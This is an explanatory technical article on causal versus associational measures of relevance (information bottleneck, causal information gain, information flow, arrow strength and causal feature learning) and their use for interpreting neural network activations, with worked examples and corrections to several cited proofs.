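# Interventional relevance variables and causal information bottlenecks

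## The information bottleneck, its target, and what an intervention is

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing a variable X into a shorter summary T while keeping the information X carries about another variable Y, called the relevance variable or target. Since 2015, researchers have used it to describe what the layers of a neural network keep and discard. The usual form measures relevance by statistical association, so a detail of X is worth keeping if it helps predict Y. A causal information bottleneck instead measures relevance by intervention, meaning what happens to Y when someone sets T from outside.

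The difference bears on a basic problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For every input, a network produces a large set of activations, the numbers its internal units take on. Researchers can recover a great deal of information from these activations, such as the part of speech of a word, the state of a board game, or the position of a sentence in a story. The problem is to determine which of the encoded information matters, and to what. An activation might matter to the next word, to a word fifty positions later, or only to some other activation.

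### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is more predictable, so its entropy is lower, about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y left once X is known. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a friend calls out the result, but is wrong one time in ten. Hearing the call reduces uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47, so the call carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin also carries 0.53 bits about the call, and the number does not indicate that the coin caused the call.

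### How the bottleneck works

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a gap in the theory of lossy compression. Rate distortion theory gives the shortest code for a signal at a chosen level of error, but someone has to supply the function that scores the errors, and for something like speech nobody knows the right one. Tishby and his co-authors supplied a second variable in its place. Their method looks for the summary T that minimises

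I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The minimisation varies only the encoder q(t | x), the probability that a value x of X receives the summary value t. It penalises I(X;T), the number of bits about X that the summary keeps, and rewards I(T;Y), the number of bits that the summary carries about the target. The weight β ≥ 0 sets the trade-off, so that one bit about Y offsets β bits about X. At β = 0 the best summary puts every x into a single class, and as β grows the summary becomes as detailed as one likes. Because T depends only on X (and perhaps some independent noise), it can never carry more information about Y than X does.

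The best summary of X depends on the target Y, even when X stays the same. Let X be a pair of independent fair coins, A and B, and let the target be A. A summary that copies both coins scores 2 − β, one that copies only A scores 1 − β, and a constant summary scores 0. For any β above 1, keeping A and dropping B gives the lowest score, which is the best. If the target is B instead, the best summary keeps B and drops A. If the target is whether the coins match, the best summary records only that, and carries no information about either coin on its own.

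The general solution has the same property. Tishby and his co-authors proved that an optimal encoder satisfies

q(t | x) = q(t) · exp(−β · D[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t)]) / Z(x, β),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The value x enters only through p(y | x), its prediction for the target. Two values of X with the same prediction get the same encoding, however different they are in other respects. In the speech example of Tishby and colleagues, a transcript as the target makes the words relevant, while the speaker's identity as the target makes the voice relevant.

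### The output as target, and what it can miss

In a neural network, Y is usually the output, such as the correct label for an image or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trace this use to a 2015 proposal by Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky, who described each layer by its mutual information with the network's input and output. Experiments on small networks in 2017 found two phases of training, one in which layers gain information about the label and a longer one in which they lose information about the input. Later studies disagreed about how general the second phase is, partly because mutual information is hard to estimate for activations with many dimensions. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a review that found that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results.

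*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) later applied this approach to language models. It tracked a seven-billion-parameter model through training and found a similar pattern. Information about the following text rose first, and then information about the preceding text fell, which brought the model close to the bound on optimal compression. The target is in principle all of the text that follows, but most long contexts occur only once in the data, so the paper approximates contexts with short runs of tokens, and most of its results use single tokens.

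Such work measures how well a network compresses for prediction, which may not be the same as measuring what is important inside the network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple process that shows the difficulty. It emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and both are equally likely. So both observers give even odds for the next symbol, but they differ about the one after it. Following "01" it is certain to be 0, and following "10" it is 1 with probability three quarters. By the formula above, a bottleneck with the next symbol as its target must encode the two histories identically, although predicting later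 symbols well requires keeping them apart.

Trained networks represent such histories differently. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the two differ. An ideal observer of this process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between these states in the network's activations closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover the states from all layers combined but not from the last layer alone, so some of the distinctions were lost by the last layer.

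Similarly, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a transformer on random games of Othello and tested whether its activations encode squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The activations do encode these squares, though less reliably than the squares that affect the next legal moves. The training signal explains this. Predictions at later positions use activations from earlier ones, so training rewards a network for computing something before it is needed (pre-caching). The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others (circuit sharing).

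One repair is to widen the target from the next token to later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes a step of this kind, skipping a layer only at early positions and measuring the change in predictions only at later positions. A wider target would distinguish the two histories in the 0, 1, random process. It would still miss a state that affects other internal states but never affects the text, or affects it only in situations that the test data do not contain. For such a state, one could use an internal target, which is an activation or feature inside the network.

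There is still a decent argument for keeping the output as the target. Networks pack many features into few dimensions, which makes some connections large but useless. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a strong connection in a one-layer transformer from the token "IN" to the continuation "utions", a pair that never occurs in the training text. Its score, based on the change in output probabilities, is about three orders of magnitude below those of the most effective connections from the same token. Removing the 70% of connections that scored lowest raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. A measure that doesn't use the output needs another way to screen out such connections. However, a one-layer model is close to the best case for an output-based score, because no feature computed after its single attention step can reach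 a later position. Connections that end on the model's internals generally scored lower, and it's not obvious how much of that would carry over to a deep network.

Evidence from hidden states also doesn't show that networks plan. Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a Google language model, the features with relatively more influence on later tokens contributed less to predicting tokens several places ahead.

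### Encoded is not the same as used

The results on belief states and Othello squares rest largely on probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the rest of the network uses it. With circuit sharing, for example, a feature can be present at a position where nothing depends on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even when the model's weights were random and it had learned nothing.

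Changing the target to an internal variable does not establish causation, because mutual information with that variable is still only association. To find out whether one variable affects another, one has to change the first and observe whether the second changes.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model makes this idea precise. It consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as removing all arrows into X from the graph. The arrows out of X remain, so the effects of X respond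 to the new value but its causes do not.

The distribution of Y under an intervention, p(y | do(X = x)), can differ from the ordinary conditional distribution p(y | x). *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a very small example in which a variable U is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both X and Y copy U. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 cuts its link to U and reveals nothing about U, so the probability that Y = 1 is still p. When p = 1/2, X and Y share one bit of mutual information, even though setting X has no effect on Y. U is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even when neither affects the other.

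Confounding can make the standard bottleneck keep variables that have no effect on the target. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, take the example of mutations at four positions in a mouse gene, with body mass as the target. Laboratory strains are heavier than strains derived from wild mice and carry different mutations, so a mutation that is common in wild-derived mice will correlate with low body mass even if it has no effect on mass. The bottleneck keeps this mutation because it predicts mass, so a breeder who used the summary to choose which mutations to alter could pick one that makes no difference.

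### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network fits the definition almost directly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. These are structural equations, and the graph is the order of computation. The network is deterministic given its input, so all the probabilities come from the distribution of inputs. Setting a unit to zero is an intervention on one coordinate of a layer. So is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

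Geneticists rarely have the equations of the system they study. Simoes and colleagues have to assume that someone has measured enough other variables to work out the effects of interventions from observational data. With a network, the experimenter has every equation and can rerun the computation with any activation changed, which makes confounding easy to remove. Confounding is still common, because all the activations are computed from the same input and so correlate whether or not one feeds into another.

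Suppose the input is one fair bit. Units a and b in the first hidden layer both copy it, and unit c in the second layer copies b.

| Quantity | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with c | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| c after setting the unit to 0 | still equal to the input | always 0 |
| c after setting the unit to 1 | still equal to the input | always 1 |

The standard bottleneck, applied to the pair (a, b) with c as the target, gives the same score to a summary that keeps a and one that keeps b, because the two units are equal on every input. But only b affects c. Causal information gain, which measures how much interventions on one variable reduce uncertainty about another, is 0 bits from a to c and 1 bit from b to c.

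### The target and the intervention family

A researcher who moves from association to intervention still has to choose two things. One is the target. In the example, the target was c, an internal unit. The same interventions could give a different ranking with the network's output as the target, for instance if nothing downstream depended on c.

The other is the intervention family, meaning which variables are set, to which values, singly or jointly, and how often each intervention is made. Suppose the example is changed so that c is 1 whenever a or b (or both) is 1. Setting either one alone to zero then has no effect on c for any input, because the other still carries the bit. Setting both to zero fixes c at 0, and setting a alone to one fixes c at 1. A researcher who only zeroes single units would conclude that neither matters to c. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this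 as a general problem for causal methods, called overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, so removing one changes little.

Existing theory doesn't settle the choice of interventions. Causal abstraction, the study of when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, underlies much work on the inner mechanisms of networks, but *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states that causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. The causal bottleneck also leaves this choice open. Setting a summary T to some value means setting X to one of the values that T summarises, and someone has to choose the probabilities. Simoes and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over the values of X, which gives rare values the same weight as common ones.

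## Measuring how much setting one variable changes another

The most common way to measure an effect is to compare averages. For a variable X that is either 0 or 1, the average causal effect is the mean of Y after setting X to 1, minus the mean of Y after setting X to 0. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that this measure misses any change in Y that does not change its mean, such as a change in how much Y varies.

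An alternative is to measure effects in bits. If X is the only cause of Y and the two have no confounder, mutual information is a natural choice, because all the information they share comes from X's effect on Y. It is not suitable when there is a confounder, and the main candidates to replace it are causal information gain, information flow, and a measure based on cutting arrows in the causal graph. These can give very different values, such as −1, 0 and 1 bits respectively for one small circuit of four bits.

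### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, adapt mutual information by setting X where the usual definition has someone observe it. An experimenter draws a value x from a distribution X′, independently of everything else in the system, and sets X to x. Y then follows the distribution p(y | do(X = x)), which has an entropy of its own. The causal entropy is the average of these entropies over the draws:

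H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = Σₓ p(X′ = x) · H(Y | do(X = x)).

The causal information gain is the drop from the ordinary entropy of Y to the causal entropy:

I_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′)).

X′ is the intervention distribution, which the paper calls an intervention protocol. It must be chosen, whereas for ordinary conditional entropy the data determine how often each x occurs. Simoes and colleagues interpret the gain as the control X provides over Y, meaning how far setting X goes towards determining Y. Philosophers of science had proposed the same quantity in 2015, with every value of X equally likely, as a measure of how specific a causal relation is.

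Their example is an ice-cream shop. Half the days are warm (W = 1) and the rest are cold (W = 0). The shop advertises on a quarter of days (X₂ = 1), whatever the weather. Sales are Y = W + X₂, so they are low (0), medium (1) or high (2). The number of people in shorts, X₁, equals W except on one day in 64, when it is one higher. The owner can't change the weather and wants to know whether to change the number of people in shorts or the advertising.

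Sales have an entropy of 1.41 bits. Knowing the number of shorts lowers this to 0.85 bits, so the two share about 0.55 bits of mutual information. (The paper prints 0.56 because it subtracts rounded entropies.) Knowing instead whether the shop advertised lowers the entropy to 1 bit, so advertising and sales share 0.41 bits. An owner who used mutual information to choose what to do would hand out shorts rather than advertise.

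Setting the number of shorts affects neither the weather nor the advertising, so the entropy of sales stays at 1.41 bits and the causal information gain is zero. Setting the advertising leaves only the weather uncertain, which contributes 1 bit of entropy, so the gain is 0.41 bits. This equals the mutual information between advertising and sales, because the two have no confounder. In general, without a confounder, setting X to x and observing X = x give the same distribution of Y. The gain then equals the mutual information if the experimenter sets each value as often as it naturally occurs.

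### Information flow and effective information

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had earlier taken a different route, which they introduce by comparison with a river. Hydrologists track water by adding a dye that doesn't occur in the river and looking for it downstream. One could similarly inject independent noise into a system and look for mutual information between the noise and other variables. But amounts of water add up and amounts of information do not, so the result would not show how much information moves through the system when nobody is injecting noise. They therefore define information flow from the causal graph:

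I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) · log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

This is the mutual information between the value someone sets X to and the resulting value of Y. The denominator is the distribution of Y for an observer who knows that someone set X at random but doesn't know which value they chose. Ay and Polani weight each x by its natural frequency p(x), but the formula works with any intervention distribution. When the intervention distribution is uniform over the values of X, the quantity is usually called effective information.

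Another version of information flow holds other variables fixed by intervention while X varies. Ay and Polani prove that if this version is above zero, some directed path runs from X to Y without passing through the fixed variables. They use it to distinguish two systems that produce identical observations. In both, two units always hold opposite bits, and both bits flip at every step. In the first system each unit copies the other's previous bit, and in the second each unit inverts its own. Transfer entropy, a common measure for time series, is the information that one unit's past adds about the other once the other's own past is known. It is zero in both systems because each unit's own past predicts it perfectly. With the receiving unit's past held fixed, the information flow is 1 bit in the copying system and 0 in the inverting one.

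Information flow and causal information gain are closely related. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, prove that causal entropy is an ordinary conditional entropy, namely that of Y given X in a system where X follows X′ in place of its usual causes. Let H(Y | do(X = X′)) be the entropy of Y in that system for someone who doesn't know the value of X. Then, for the same X′:

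- information flow = H(Y | do(X = X′)) − H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′))
- causal information gain = H(Y) − H_c(Y | do(X ~ X′))

Information flow and causal information gain both subtract the causal entropy from the entropy of Y, but information flow uses the entropy of Y in the randomised system, while causal information gain uses its entropy in the undisturbed system. The two measures therefore differ by the amount that randomising X changes the entropy of Y.

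In the ice-cream shop, uniform interventions mean advertising on half of days rather than a quarter. This raises the entropy of sales from 1.41 to 1.5 bits, so the effective information is 0.5 bits, while the gain stays at 0.41. The gain can also be larger than the flow. In an example from the 2024 paper, Y is the sum of two fair bits, and the experimenter sets one of them to 1 only a third of the time. The entropy of Y is 1.5 bits without intervention, 1.46 when the experimenter sets the bit this way, and 1 once the bit's value is known. The gain is therefore 0.5 bits and the flow is 0.46.

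The two measures differ most when the experimenter only sets X to one value. Information flow is then zero, because an observer already knows what X will be. The gain can still be nonzero, because it compares Y under the intervention with Y without it. Many ablation experiments on neural networks only set a unit to zero, so information flow is zero in them however large the effect of the ablation is.

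### When the gain is zero or negative

The choice of baseline also causes problems for the gain. The gain compares two amounts of uncertainty, regardless of which values of Y are likely, so an intervention can change Y a great deal and still have a gain of zero.

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Simoes and colleagues show this with a small model. M and N are independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability q. X equals N when M = 0 and the opposite of N when M = 1. Y equals X when M = 1 and the opposite of X when M = 0. If nobody intervenes, Y is the opposite of N whatever M is, so Y = 1 with probability 1 − q.

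If someone sets X to 1, then Y = 1 only when M = 1, which has probability q. If someone sets X to 0, then Y = 1 only when M = 0, which has probability 1 − q. The appendix gives q in both cases, which is wrong for X = 0. The paper's conclusion still holds, because a bit that is 1 with probability q has the same entropy as a bit that is 1 with probability 1 − q. The causal entropy therefore equals H(Y), and the gain is zero for every intervention distribution.

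But the mistake hides how large the effect is. With the appendix's figures, setting X to 0 or to 1 would make no difference to Y. With the correct figures and q = 0.1, switching X from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that Y = 1 from 90% to 10%, yet the gain is still exactly zero. The effective information, for which X is set to 0 and 1 equally often, is 0.53 bits, because learning the setting reduces an observer's uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0.47. If the experimenter instead sets X to 1 only 18% of the time, its natural frequency, the information flow is 0.33 bits.

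Someone who wants Y to be 0 can raise the chance of that from 10% to 90% by setting X to 1, so it would be strange to say that X gives them no control over Y. The gain is zero because Y is 90% predictable both before and after X is set. A non-zero gain proves that X affects Y, but X can also affect Y when the gain is zero, contrary to a claim in the philosophical literature that a non-zero gain is equivalent to causation.

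The gain can also be negative. In the 2024 paper's example, X is 1 one time in ten. Y is 0 whenever X = 0, and is a fair coin when X = 1. Without intervention, Y is nearly always 0 and its entropy is 0.29 bits. The entropy of Y is 0 bits when the experimenter sets X to 0 and 1 bit when the experimenter sets X to 1. If the experimenter sets the two values equally often, the average is 0.5 bits, so the gain is −0.21 bits. (The published proof gives H(Y) as 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a variable with two values and would make the gain positive.) A ranking by gain would put X below a variable with no effect on Y, even though the effective information here is 0.31 bits.

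Information flow is never negative, but it can be zero even when intervening on one variable changes the distribution of another. Ay and Polani describe a fair coin W with two copies, A and B, and a bit Z that is 1 when the copies differ. Without intervention they never differ, so Z is always 0. If someone sets A to either 0 or 1, B still follows the coin, so Z becomes a fair coin flip. Both settings give Z the same distribution, so the information flow from A to Z is 0 bits. The gain is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. A negative gain is hard to interpret as an amount of influence, but here it reflects the loss of stability in Z when an intervention replaces A's normal behaviour.

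### Cutting an arrow instead of setting a variable

Janzing and colleagues started from a list of properties that a measure of causal strength should have. Their measure applies to an arrow in the causal graph, or a set of arrows. They propose five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still fit the data. More exactly, each variable must be independent of everything it doesn't affect once its remaining direct causes are known.
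- If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y given the other direct causes of Y.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure has to satisfy all five, but they do show that most existing measures violate at least one.

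The first postulate rules out both causal information gain and information flow. Let X and Z be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 when they differ. Y is a fair coin whatever value someone gives X, so both measures are zero. Yet flipping X always flips Y, and a graph without the arrow X → Y would wrongly imply that Y is independent of X once Z is known. Both measures miss this effect because they average over Z before comparing distributions. In a network, the equivalent is averaging over inputs, so a unit that changes its target on every input could still score zero.

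Holding Z fixed by intervention solves this case, and the information flow becomes 1 bit. But Janzing and colleagues object that the result then depends on how the causes of Y affect each other. If X is a copy of Z, fixing Z also fixes X, so the flow from X to Y is zero. If Z is a copy of X, X can still vary when Z is fixed, and the flow is 1 bit. X and Z have the same joint distribution in both cases, and Y responds to them in the same way, so under the third postulate the two flows should be equal.

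Their own measure treats each arrow as a wire carrying the value of X to Y. To find the strength of the wire, one cuts it and feeds the loose end with random values that have the same distribution as X but are independent of everything else. X itself keeps its value, and so do its effects along other arrows. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. With z for the values of the other direct causes of Y, it is

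C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | x′, z) ].

The paper illustrates this with a vaccine that often fails in older people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from the decision to get vaccinated to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or who asked. The arrow's strength is how much this changes the chance of infection for people of a given age and intention.

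For the coin with two copies, cutting the arrow from A to Z turns Z from a constant 0 into a coin flip, so the arrow has a strength of 1 bit. The arrow matters because without it Z could not be 0 both when B is 0 and when B is 1. The same relation has a gain of −1 and a flow of 0.

The strength is fairly simple to estimate when the structural equations are available. Janzing and colleagues suggest shuffling the column for X in a table of samples, recomputing Y with the other causes and the noise unchanged, and then estimating the divergence between the original and recomputed samples. In a neural network, the shuffling step corresponds to activation patching on a single connection, with the replacement taken from a randomly chosen input.

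Cutting several arrows at once requires an independent random source for each arrow. Suppose we cut the arrows from A and B to Z but replace their inputs with matching random values. Z would still always be 0, so the pair would have zero strength even though each arrow alone has a strength of 1 bit. This violates the last postulate, which is why Janzing and his co-authors modified an earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer that kept the values matched.

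Researchers who can't intervene sometimes use conditional mutual information. *Directed Information* (2026) describes a procedure that first identifies and adjusts for confounders, then uses conditional mutual information to measure the strength of the causal relations. Janzing and colleagues prove that for a single arrow into Y, the conditional mutual information given the other causes equals the arrow's strength when the causes are independent, but can underestimate it when they are not. If one cause is almost a copy of another, knowing the second leaves almost nothing to learn from the first. For the arrow from A to Z, the conditional mutual information given B is 0 bits. This underestimation could be a serious problem in neural networks, where many activations correlate strongly.

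The table below compares the measures, in bits, on the examples so far. The gain uses uniform interventions and the information flow uses natural frequencies. The papers print only some of these figures, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| Relation | Mutual information | Causal information gain | Information flow | Effective information | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts → sales | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no arrow |
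| Advertising → sales | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| X → Y, zero-gain example (q = 0.1) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| X → Y, where Y is a coin flip only if X = 1 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| A → Z, where Z is 1 if two copies differ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the advertising row, arrow strength is the highest value because it is calculated with the weather known. Once the temperature is known, advertising completely determines sales. The other measures are calculated with the weather uncertain, so their values for advertising are lower.

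Arrow strength handles these examples best, but it applies only to direct connections, and a unit in a deep network usually affects a distant one through many intermediate steps. The supplement to the paper by Janzing and colleagues discusses the problem of defining total influence. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that arrow strength satisfies all the postulates but doesn't attribute influence to its origin. The strength of X → Y doesn't depend on how X arises from its own causes, so a variable that only passes on a signal can score as highly as the one that produced it.

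### Which rules for mutual information still hold

The causal information bottleneck uses causal information gain as its relevance term, so it matters which of the usual rules for mutual information also hold for causal information gain. Simoes and colleagues examined these rules in 2024.

The gain from X to Y need not equal the gain from Y to X, as one would want from a causal measure. A causal graph has no cycles, so X and Y cannot both affect each other, and at least one of the two gains must be zero. The gain can also be negative, as the example with the coin flip showed.

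The chain rule holds when one splits the target into parts. If the target is a pair (Y₁, Y₂), then for any intervention distribution

I_c(Y₁, Y₂ | do(X)) = I_c(Y₁ | do(X)) + I_c(Y₂ | Y₁, do(X)).

The last term is a conditional gain, H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H_c(Y₂ | Y₁, do(X)), where the experimenter first sets X and then observes Y₁. In the paper's example, a radiologist injects a contrast agent before a scan. The conditional gain is how much more information this scan provides about the disease than a scan taken as usual. The paper separately defines the total information about the disease in a scan with the agent as post-intervention mutual information. For a network, the chain rule lets one divide a whole layer's gain among its units, although each unit's share depends on the order in which one takes them, and some shares may be negative.

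The data-processing inequality does not hold for the gain. For mutual information, the inequality means that in a chain X → Y → Z, Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. The 2024 paper gives a chain in which the gain is larger for Z than for Y. X is equally likely to be x₁ or x₂. If X is x₁, Y is y₁ or y₂ with equal probability, and if X is x₂, Y is y₃. Z records only whether Y is y₃. Without intervention, Y has an entropy of 1.5 bits and Z has 1 bit. If an experimenter always sets X to x₁, Y's entropy falls to 1 bit, because y₁ and y₂ are still equally likely, and Z's falls to 0, because Y is never y₃. The gain is therefore 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z, even though X can only affect Z through Y.

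The violation depends on the intervention distribution. If the experimenter sets X to x₁ and x₂ equally often, both gains are 1 bit. In a chain like this, information flow satisfies the inequality under any intervention distribution, because it is an ordinary mutual information in the randomised system.

If the output depends only on a layer after a given unit, the unit's information flow to the output cannot exceed its flow to that whole layer. Causal information gain has no such bound, so a unit with a small gain for the layer could still have a large gain for the output.

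## Grouping states that have the same effects

Information flow and the other measures of causal strength give a single number for how much X affects Y. They don't identify which differences between the values of X matter to Y. One way to find these is to group together any two values x and x′ that have the same effect, meaning that

p(y | do(X = x)) = p(y | do(X = x′)) for every y.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) calls each group a causal class and the set of groups the causal partition. The class of x is enough to predict what happens to Y when someone sets X to x, and any coarser grouping would lose some of that information.

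This approach, causal feature learning, was developed for images, where X is an image and Y is a behaviour that the image may trigger. The features of an image are made up of its pixels, not caused by them, so the only way to change a feature is to change pixels. The same is true of a vector of activations in a neural network and any feature computed from it.

In their main example, an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The vertical bar appears exactly when a hidden fair coin is on, and the coin being on also makes the behaviour more likely. The horizontal bar appears independently in half of the images and itself makes the behaviour more likely. For illustration, suppose the behaviour has probability 0.1 when the coin is off and there is no horizontal bar, 0.4 with only the coin on, 0.6 with only the horizontal bar, and 0.9 with both.

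| Bars in the image | p(Y = 1 given X = x) | p(Y = 1 given do(X = x)) | Causal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 | 2 |

Seeing a vertical bar reveals that the coin is on. Drawing one into the image does not affect the coin, so the interventional probabilities average over both of its states. The four kinds of image give four different predictions, so they form four observational classes, which are groups of values with the same p(y | x). They form only two causal classes, because only the horizontal bar affects the behaviour.

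Causal classes separate the two values of X in the earlier example, where X had a large effect on Y but a causal information gain of zero. But like causal information gain and information flow, they can miss an effect that depends on another cause. For example, if Y indicates whether X differs from an independent fair coin, both values of X are in the same class.

The definition compares the effects of single values of X without averaging over them, so it needs no intervention distribution. It assumes that one can set the whole of X to any of its values while the other causes of Y keep their usual distribution.

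### An internal target

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extended the definition to targets with many dimensions. In their example, the target is the activity of 100 simulated neurons shown the same kind of image, rather than a behaviour. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. An image with both bars therefore produces both responses 64% of the time. The other half of the neurons are unaffected by the image, but fire in a rhythm of their own half the time.

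The method also groups the values of the target, putting two recordings in the same class if each image is as likely to produce one as the other. Chalupka and colleagues generated 10,000 images, divided equally among four kinds, and one recording for each image. Their algorithm estimated how likely each recording was after each image, clustered the images by their effects and the recordings by their causes, and merged similar clusters. It recovered four classes of image and four of response, and these classes did not depend on the rhythm in the unresponsive neurons. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each class according to whether this rhythm was present. The data were ideal, however, because the researchers already knew which features to vary.

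The classes depend on which part of the activity is the target. If the target is only the pulse, the four classes of image merge into two, those with a horizontal bar and those without one.

### What observation can reveal

Finding the causal classes directly would take an experiment for every value of X, which is impractical for images. Chalupka and colleagues proposed the causal coarsening theorem to reduce the number of experiments. It applies when X and Y are discrete, X comes before Y, and hidden variables may influence both. According to the theorem, among all such distributions with a given observational partition, almost all have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it, meaning that each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes. The exceptions have measure zero, so a distribution drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

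If so, one experiment per observational class would be enough. In the example with bars, a researcher could sort the images into four classes by observation, test one image from each, and merge the classes whose test images had the same effect. Observation alone would not show which classes to merge.

However, the published theorem seems too strong. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.5, instead of 0.4 and 0.6, when only the coin is on or only a horizontal bar is present. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar now give the same prediction, so they share an observational class. But setting the image to one with only a vertical bar gives the behaviour a probability of 0.3, and setting it to one with only a horizontal bar gives 0.7. The two kinds of image are therefore in different causal classes, so the causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational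 one.

Chalupka and colleagues also give counterexamples, but treat them as measure-zero cases. The two predictions are equal by coincidence, but the theorem takes the observational classes as given, so that equality is already assumed, and it doesn't make the effects equal. Changing 0.5 to another shared value still leaves the effects 0.4 apart. In general, equal predictions and equal effects are separate equations, and most distributions that satisfy one don't satisfy the other.

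The appendix establishes a weaker result. If all the probabilities can vary freely, two values with different effects almost never give exactly the same prediction. This doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed, because under the same condition hardly any two values would share an observational class.

Testing one value per class is still reasonable if the values in a class give the same prediction for the same reason, as with two images that differ only in the bar's position. This is an assumption about the system, and one could check it with little extra work by testing a second value from each class.

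Chalupka and colleagues tried the method on simulated images with bars and random noise. They labelled each image with the effect of its observational class and trained a small network to predict the effect. They then used the network to find the smallest edit to an image that should change its effect, checked the edited image against the true model, added the result to the training data, and repeated these steps. At first, almost 40% of the edits failed to change the effect. After 20 rounds only about 6% failed, and the network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and to ignore vertical ones. Many early edits failed even though the network had correct causal labels for its training images from the start. Those labels were not enough for it to predict the effects of edited images, which look unlike the training data.

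### The cost of exact equality

With finite data, two estimated distributions are almost never exactly equal. The algorithm of Chalupka and colleagues therefore merges clusters whose distributions differ by less than a threshold, though they say it's best in practice to merge clusters by hand. A threshold alone doesn't define classes. If probabilities within 0.05 of each other count as equal, then 0.70 matches 0.74 and 0.74 matches 0.78, but 0.70 doesn't match 0.78.

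Requiring exact equality would be a problem even with unlimited data, because a difference of 0.001 in the probability of Y puts two values in different classes, just as a difference of 0.8 does. Chalupka and colleagues accept that causal classes may be barely coarser than the original values, or no coarser. This seems likely in a trained network, where activations are continuous and most changes affect later layers at least slightly. The rule for grouping the target's values is also strict, since it separates two recordings if one is always twice as likely as the other, even though they carry the same information about the image.

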